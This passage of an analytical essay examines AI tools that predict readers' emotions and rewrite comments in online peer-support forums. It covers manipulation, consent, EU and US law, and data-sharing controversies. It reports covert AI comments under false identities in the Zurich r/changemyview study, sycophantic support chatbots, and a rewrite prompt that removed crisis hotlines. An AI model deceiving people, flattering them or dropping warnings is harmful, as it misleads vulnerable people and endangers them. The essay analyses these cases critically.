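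Something is wrong here on each account of manipulation. The seeker can't see the platform's influence, and the new wording soothes them without helping them decide what to do. If they are exhausted, it also makes giving up easier. On Barnhill's account, it replaces fitting anger with calm that leaves them worse off. The supporter has probably done nothing wrong, since "be gentle with yourself" looks like ordinary kindness.

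The platform's designers needn't have planned any of this. Even if they chose calm as the target emotion because people seeking support seemed better off when calm, the tool would still favour the second comment, so good intentions are a poor safeguard. It would be better to show the supporter what the rewrite leaves out, and to switch off the target emotion when a post reports abuse or danger, or complains about the platform.

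It also helps to ask whether the seeker would accept the target if they knew about it. Someone who can't sleep before an exam would probably be glad of wording chosen to calm them, but the seeker whose reports were ignored would probably be furious.

### Two experiments without consent

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week without telling them. For some users, it hid some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some that contained negative words. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations.

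An effect that small doesn't excuse the experiment, because Facebook couldn't have known its size in advance, and no one can tell from an average how the most vulnerable users reacted. The researchers also noted that tiny effects add up on a network of that size.

"Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks" treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal published its concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Users had agreed to let Facebook handle their data, which is quite different from agreeing to let it try to change their mood.

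The University of Zurich's experiment came closer to what a rewriting tool does. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on 1,061 posts in r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes how language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.

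The researchers analyzed the 478 posts that had not since been deleted. Posters said that the AI comment had changed their view 18% of the time when it used their personal details and 17% when it didn't, compared with about 3% for ordinary human comments. Guessing at strangers' private characteristics therefore made the comments barely more persuasive, although it was one of the most objectionable parts of the study.

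A researcher had checked every comment for harmful content, and the university's ethics committee had approved the project. As planned, the researchers told the community only afterwards, in April 2025, and the moderators were outraged. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some of the accounts had claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

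The posters had asked for persuasion, so trying to change their minds wasn't wrong in itself. They hadn't agreed to be research subjects or to let a program guess their ethnicity, and they had no reason to expect invented life stories. Similarly, someone who seeks support has asked for comfort but hasn't agreed to every method of producing it. The ConvoWizard researchers had taken a better approach in the same forum by asking the moderators first and announcing the study publicly.

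Consent to a support tool should be specific. A notice that "members may use AI writing help" leaves out the most important fact, that the program predicts readers' emotions and favours wording that produces a chosen emotion. The best time to ask is when seekers join or change their settings, because someone posting during a crisis is likely to agree to anything.

### What EU law requires in late 2026

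The EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans, both in force since February 2025. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

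The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique. Distress alone isn't on the list, so a seeker with long-term depression might count as having a disability, while someone having a terrible month at work probably wouldn't.

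A tool that suggests "It must be a real struggle!" clearly breaks neither ban. A tool that talked people out of reporting abuse might break one, if someone could show that it had distorted their decision and that serious harm was likely. That would be hard to prove from a single gentle comment. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

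The Act's separate rules for "emotion recognition" cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so they don't apply to a program that reads only the words of a post. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat typing patterns as biometric, so the rules would cover a tool that guessed a seeker's mood from the rhythm of their keystrokes. One of the Act's reasons for caution is that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. This is just as true of text, as the errors with African American Vernacular English show.

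The Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) explain these duties in detail but aren't binding. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved the content of a draft but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. The table applies the duties to a comment that a supporter has reworded with a tool's help.

| Duty | Who must comply | Does it cover the comment? |
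|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | The tool's provider | No, if the supporter properly reviews and sends it |
| Mark AI-generated or altered content so that software can detect it | The tool's provider | Probably for a full rewrite, but not for standard editing |
| Tell people that emotion recognition is in use | The organisation using it | No, if the tool reads only text |
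| Label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest | The organisation using the AI | Almost certainly not |

The first answer depends on the supporter reading the text. The European Commission warns that the duty doesn't disappear just because a human could review the text. The first answer would therefore be weaker for a tool that let supporters post whole replies unread than it is for HAILEY.

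Marking is the duty most likely to affect a rewriting tool. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of exempt editing, and the Act also exempts changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. LLUMI's long rewrites would probably need a mark, while replacing "Don't worry!" is harder to classify. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline that has just passed. The mark is meant to be read by software, so a seeker would have to run a detection tool to find it. Hiding a reliable mark in a ten-word comment is also very difficult.

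The Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to a supporter who comments as a private individual, although the tool's provider still has its own duties. So in the most likely case, where a volunteer posts a phrase the tool suggested, the seeker would get no visible notice under the Act.

The Act also does little about gradual shifts in what a community says. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased edits to people's posts are problematic but legal. Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, says in the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) that this is a kind of influence "the law has yet to catch up with". The EU's Digital Services Act requires only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks, including those to civic discourse and mental well-being.

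Covert research may be exempt from the AI Act's transparency duties too. The European Commission says these duties don't apply to systems put into service solely for scientific research, and gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell they are speaking to an AI. Researchers running an experiment like Zurich's might therefore not have to tell their subjects about the AI under the Act, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

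## How could vulnerable people be harmed?

A badly judged comment may do more harm in a support community than in a work email, because the reader may be frightened, exhausted or thinking about suicide. No platform appears to run a tool that combines forecasting and rewriting, so most of the harms people fear from one remain hypothetical. Tests of similar systems, such as support chatbots, give some idea of which fears are realistic. One fear came true when a helpline let a company use messages from people in crisis to build commercial software.

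### When the tool prefers comfort to candour

A tool that favours wording that gets cheerful replies will tend to remove unwelcome messages, including warnings. Suppose a seeker writes, "I've been doubling my sleeping pills and I'm finally getting some rest." A supporter drafts, "That can be dangerous. Please call a pharmacist today." The tool suggests, "I'm so glad you're sleeping! Maybe mention it at your next appointment." The rewrite would probably get warmer thanks, but the seeker might go on doubling the dose for weeks.

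In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, eight experienced counsellors played difficult seekers in conversations with Chinese support chatbots. They complained of repetitive validation and too much agreement, and warned that a chatbot that sides too strongly with the seeker could reinforce a one-sided view of a conflict. Much of what PARTNER and LLUMI learned to produce is warmth. A 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in the same paper, found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

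But a more comforting comment isn't always more hopeful. A classifier rated LLUMI's rewrites slightly less hopeful than the original comments (0.77 compared with 0.86, where 1 is the most hopeful).

Over time, seekers could also learn to hide their distress. If supporters' comments all seem written to get a grateful reply, a seeker who still feels terrible may write "thanks, that helps" to avoid disappointing anyone. The tool would count this reply as a success and, if its makers retrained it on recent threads, would learn to encourage more comments like the ones that prompted it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

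Designers can protect warnings by letting the tool change a warning's tone but not its urgency. In the example, it could suggest "I'm glad you're sleeping, but that dose can be dangerous. Please call a pharmacist today." Protecting honest replies is harder. The tool would have to stop treating "I still feel awful" as a failure, since someone seeking support may say that only to a person they trust.

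### Posts about suicide

LLUMI's training data comes from r/SuicideWatch, where a comment's wording may matter more than almost anywhere else online. Kim and colleagues say they want to help members write warmer, clearer and safer comments, not to replace them or provide crisis intervention. They chose this forum partly because its moderators enforce strong norms, which should make its votes a better guide to good support.

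However, the prompt behind LLUMI's rewrites included the instruction "Do not suggest any type of hotline or crisis resource". Its example of what to avoid was a message telling anyone in immediate danger to call emergency services or 988, the US crisis line. The instruction appears under "Tone and Style", next to a ban on emojis, so it was apparently meant to make the rewrites sound like ordinary Reddit comments.

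That purpose is reasonable. Someone who has just described wanting to die may take a pasted phone number as a sign that the commenter wants somebody else to deal with them. Ten comments with the same number are no more useful than one, and the platform could display the number at the top of the thread.

But a complete ban applies equally to a seeker who feels low and one who plans to die tonight. A nervous supporter who relies on the tool in an emergency would get a kind, fluent comment with no hint that the seeker needs anything more. The tool might also delete a hotline number the supporter had included. The prompt includes an instruction to keep useful information from the original comment, but Kim and colleagues don't report which instruction the model follows when the two conflict.

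LLUMI's safety ratings don't rule out harm to vulnerable people. Crowd workers gave its generator's comments an average of 4.49 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.95 for real comments. But they were rating whether a comment avoided harmful, judgmental or risky suggestions, and a comment can avoid those and still leave out something vital. They also didn't rate the rewrites for safety.

LLUMI may also give too much advice. Its training rewarded practical guidance, for which it received an average rating of 4.24, compared with 1.80 for real comments. Yet r/SuicideWatch advises members not to recommend specific therapies, self-help strategies or medications. On a counselling benchmark's measure of unsolicited medical advice, where lower is better, LLUMI scored 0.10 and GPT-4 scored 0.01.

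*Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared members' comments on r/SuicideWatch with replies by GPT-4o. The AI's replies matched the posts more closely in topic and style, but varied less from one another. When the prompt gave the model the most context, software measured little difference in empathy between the AI's replies and the members' comments. But psychologists on the research team noted that the AI's replies often lacked emotional depth and a sense of the person's situation.

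A current writing tool might do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and wrote whole replies instead of improving a supporter's draft. But members' comments on high-risk posts contained more empathy and more about their own experience than comments on other posts. A program has no such experience, so heavy rewriting could remove what members add to these replies.

The same study found that 19.5% of nearly 60,000 posts had no comments. Not using the tool on posts about suicide, as Sharma and colleagues chose in the HAILEY trial, avoids harmful suggestions but doesn't help people whose posts get no replies.

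A program that detects high-risk posts would help, but a platform can't rely on it. The counsellors found that chatbots often mistook indirect signs of risk for ordinary distress or a casual goodbye. A safer design would show crisis contacts on every thread in a suicide forum. If a post seemed high-risk, the tool could stop suggesting wording and show the supporter guidance from the moderators and a button to alert them.

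### When a misjudged reply makes things worse

Support seekers who are hard to help may give one-word answers, reject every suggestion, leave out the main problem or insist that nothing can ever improve. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* shows how a supportive reply can make such a conversation worse. EmoLLM, a chatbot built for emotional support, kept recommending remedies such as patience, relaxation and better communication after a simulated seeker called them impractical. The seeker's frustration turned into outright rejection.

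GPT-5.4 handled a similar conversation better. When the seeker rejected its opening question and asked for concrete help, it acknowledged the mismatch and gave specific guidance. When the seeker doubted that its suggested words would persuade their mother, it stopped adding advice and talked about setting boundaries.

Even so, GPT-5.4's score for improving seekers' moods fell from about 4.9 out of 5 with cooperative simulated seekers to 1.52 with difficult ones, the second-highest score among 17 systems. The fall doesn't show how real people would react, because the simulation had a 30% chance of forcing difficult seekers' emotions to worsen at each step. Even a perfect supporter would have struggled under those conditions. The scores also came from another language model.

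A forum supporter would probably find it harder to recover from a bad reply than GPT-5.4 did. The chatbot could change course after the seeker answered, but a supporter may post one comment and never return. The tool could make this worse if it predicted relief with great confidence, because the supporter might then ignore their own doubts. Some students may have done this when MepsBot rated their drafts highly.

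A good average effect can also hide serious harm. Suppose a rewrite makes 95 of 100 seekers feel one point better on a ten-point scale and makes the other five feel eight points worse. The average change is:

(95 × 1 − 5 × 8) / 100 = +0.55

A tool that used only the average would recommend this rewrite. A more careful design would first reject any rewrite with a higher forecast risk of severe distress than the draft, then choose the remaining rewrite most likely to bring relief. This rule depends on how accurate the forecasts of severe distress are, and the data behind them don't include seekers who leave without replying.

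Training on difficult conversations seems to help. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 1,000 conversations with cooperative simulated seekers, its safety score with difficult seekers stayed at 3.50 out of 5. Training on 1,000 difficult conversations instead raised the score to 4.00, and a mixture of both gave the best results overall. Developers of writing tools could include seekers who reject help, both in training and in the tests a tool must pass before release.

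### Errors that affect some groups more than others

SpanEmo's false detections of anger in African American Vernacular English could harm both people seeking support and people offering it. If SpanEmo labels a seeker's sadness as anger, the tool may suggest comments that calm the seeker down instead of comforting them. If it labels a supporter's friendly draft as hostile, the tool may push the supporter towards general American English. SpanEmo does make false detections, but these effects on writing suggestions are only likely.

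There is more direct evidence that rewriting makes people sound more formal. On a scale from 0 to 1, LLUMI's rewrites averaged 0.68 for formality, compared with 0.40 for the originals. This could especially disadvantage supporters who write in the seeker's own dialect, which may show that they come from the same place. Kim and colleagues trained LLUMI mainly on English-language Reddit communities and warn that it may not suit other languages and cultures. For instance, its rewrites may seem too intimate to readers who expect more reserve from strangers.

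These tools could both help and harm neurodivergent people. Some autistic people report that a program helps them judge how a message may come across, so they don't have to ask a friend every time. But the same program may misread an autistic seeker who describes a crisis in a flat, factual way, or discourage supporters from giving the plain advice that the seeker would prefer. A supporter whose natural style is blunt may also get so many warnings that they stop commenting.

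An overall accuracy figure can hide a high error rate for a small group. If a forecaster is wrong about 8% of the time for most members and 48% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of the forum, its overall error rate is only 10%. Developers should therefore report errors for each group separately. This requires knowing who belongs to each group, but a support community shouldn't have to collect its members' diagnoses. Developers could recruit paid volunteers for the tests instead.

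Seekers could also tell the tool what they want, with a setting such as "I prefer direct advice". This would help anyone whose preferences differ from the forum's average, and they wouldn't have to explain those preferences.

### People who want to cause harm

A program that can predict which comments will comfort someone in distress can also predict which ones will hurt. A bully could use these predictions to be crueller. Someone who wanted a lonely person's money, secrets or company could use the tool's rewrites to sound more caring. The tool would remove the awkward or self-serving wording that sometimes puts people on their guard.

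This harm is still hypothetical for support tools, but related experiments make it plausible. AI-written comments posted under false identities persuaded people in r/changemyview, and readers in a trust game sent slightly more money to writers whose paragraphs an AI had improved. Anyone can already ask a general-purpose chatbot to make a message sound kind, so a support tool would add most to the danger if it revealed which members were most vulnerable or what affected them most.

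The tool should therefore never show users a support seeker's distress score or let them rank seekers by it. Its makers should decide which emotions users can target and exclude harmful ones such as fear, shame or dependence. They could also limit the tool to public comments, which moderators can see, and to members with an established history, as Chang and colleagues did with ConvoWizard.

These restrictions would stop careless abusers more reliably than patient ones, who can build a history of kind comments. The tool also can't identify abusers by their wish to sound trustworthy, since honest supporters want that too. Communities would still need moderators and an easy way to report private messages.

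Open models like LLUMI make restrictions harder to enforce, because anyone who obtains one can run it without the safeguards. Kim and colleagues also warn that training on votes could teach a model to reproduce harmful behaviour if the community rewards it.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit launched in 2013, used its conversations with people in crisis to guide its volunteers. In a 2015 talk, its co-founder Nancy Lublin described a program that recognised combinations of words linked to problems such as substance abuse, then suggested questions to the volunteer or listed nearby clinics.

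From 2016, Crisis Text Line let approved academics study conversations from which it had removed identifying details. Its website ruled out commercial use, adding, "Never ever ever." *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024) reports that this promise had disappeared from the site by the end of July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed that November and in January 2018 obtained a licence to use the conversations to develop customer-service software.

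Crisis Text Line and Loris shared a chief executive for at least a year and a half, according to Silicon Republic's summary of an investigation by Politico. Crisis Text Line also owned part of Loris, which had promised it a share of revenue. Crisis Text Line's finances help explain the deal. It had an income of only $2.6 million in 2017, and its board worried about its long-term survival, according to Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users*.

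After Politico published its story on 28 January 2022, Crisis Text Line replied in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* that it shared only anonymised data with Loris and that the aim was to make customer support more empathetic. It also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that had once called the organisation "a model steward of personal data".

EPIC (2022) objected to this use of its words, saying it had been writing about academic research and had not known about Loris. It argued that no data scrubbing or terms of service could make the commercial use ethical. On 31 January, three days after the story appeared, Crisis Text Line ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received (*An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*).

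The dispute continued in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had published an account of the academic programme in 2019 as a guide for other organisations. Reierson, a former volunteer, argued that people in crisis can't give informed consent by receiving a link to terms of service, especially if they are children. The data also included volunteers' messages, and Reierson saw no sign that the volunteers had agreed to take part in research. The 2019 paper didn't mention Loris, which was already operating, or disclose that several of its authors sat on Crisis Text Line's advisory boards.

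In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, the organisation's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), replied that it had never made money from personally identifiable information and had ultimately gained nothing financially from Loris. Trujillo added that Loris did not exist during the academic pilot and had accessed no data since early 2020. Trujillo also said that volunteers had accepted a policy that mentioned research, and that texters can have their data deleted by sending "DELETE". Trujillo disclosed having previously worked for Omidyar Network, an investor in Loris.

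Pisani, Gallo and colleagues defended the 2019 paper in *Authors' Reply* on the grounds that it concerned only non-commercial research and that every project needed approval from a university ethics board. They agreed that the terms of service could have been simpler, but said that nobody on the data advisory board had known about Loris and that unpaid advisory work for a non-profit was not a conflict of interest.

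The journal disagreed with that last point and published a correction. According to the blog post *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (levon003, 2025), the journal found no attempt to deceive, but its policy had required authors to disclose advisory roles since 2017. In the editorial *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, Eysenbach (2025) accepted that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent. But he noted that ethics boards often allow research on anonymised data without informed consent, and he praised the academic programme's safeguards. He thought Crisis Text Line's main mistake may have been promising never to share data commercially and then changing course.

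That seems right, and Trujillo's reply doesn't really answer it. Removing names reduces the risk of exposing someone, but neither that nor a policy that hardly anyone reads keeps a promise about what the messages are for. Founding board member danah boyd, who defended sharing data with researchers in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), admitted knowing that people in crisis would not read the terms.

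None of these accounts reports that anyone identified a texter from the Loris data. The risk of identification would be greater for a tool on a public forum, because anyone who saw a stored copy of a seeker's post could search for one of its sentences and find the seeker's account, even if the makers had removed every name. The makers would also hold forecasts of how distressed each seeker would become, which were never public. They should delete these as promptly as drafts, so that a future owner can't sell them.

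### Which privacy laws apply to drafts and forecasts?

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that process data for them. It generally doesn't apply to a forum or browser extension, even when people post intimate details.

The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. However, the commission has limited power over non-profits, which run some support services.

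Washington State's My Health My Data Act comes closer to covering a reaction forecast, because its definition of health data includes what a program infers about someone's mental health. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data to provide a service the person requested. The maker of a writing tool may struggle to rely on that exception, since the supporter requests the help but the forecast is about the seeker. The company might argue that the seeker made the post public, but the seeker never published the forecast.

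The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and posting under a username doesn't usually make someone legally anonymous. To use this data, a tool would typically need the seeker's explicit consent or another exception listed in the regulation. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. It may allow a program to read an open post, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the writer's state of mind. Both seekers and supporters could generally ask a company for a copy of its data about them, including any forecasts or stored drafts.

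These laws give designers another reason to ask seekers directly, through a setting they can change, instead of relying on the supporter's agreement.

### Do US laws on AI therapy cover peer support?

Several US states have recently restricted AI in mental health care, mostly to stop programs from acting as therapists. Illinois passed the best-known of these laws in August 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), it reserves therapy for licensed professionals and lets a state department fine violators. The stated aims of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, include respecting people's access to community-based and faith-based support. levon003 (2025), who is not a lawyer, notes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* that the law exempts peer support and religious counselling.

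A member of r/depression who accepts a suggested phrase is therefore unlikely to break the Illinois law, but the law's exemption might not protect a company that advertised its tool as therapy.

Nevada bans AI systems programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Comforting a stranger on a forum normally wouldn't count as professional care, so a tool that helps with the wording probably falls outside the ban. Nevada also bars companies from claiming that their systems can provide such care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and limits the sharing of users' information. A writing tool that never talks to the person seeking support is probably not a mental health chatbot under Utah's law.

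Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026, including Colorado and Maine. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), these laws rely mainly on states' power to license mental health professionals. Peer supporters don't need a licence, so this approach tends not to cover them or their tools.

That is good for volunteers, who shouldn't need legal advice to write a kind comment, but it leaves people seeking support with little protection. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that seven states set rules for consumer chatbots in 2026, and many of those rules deal with detecting mental health crises. In those states, a company may have to detect when a suicidal person is writing to its chatbot, but the makers of a program that rewrites a stranger's reply to that person on a forum may have no such duty.
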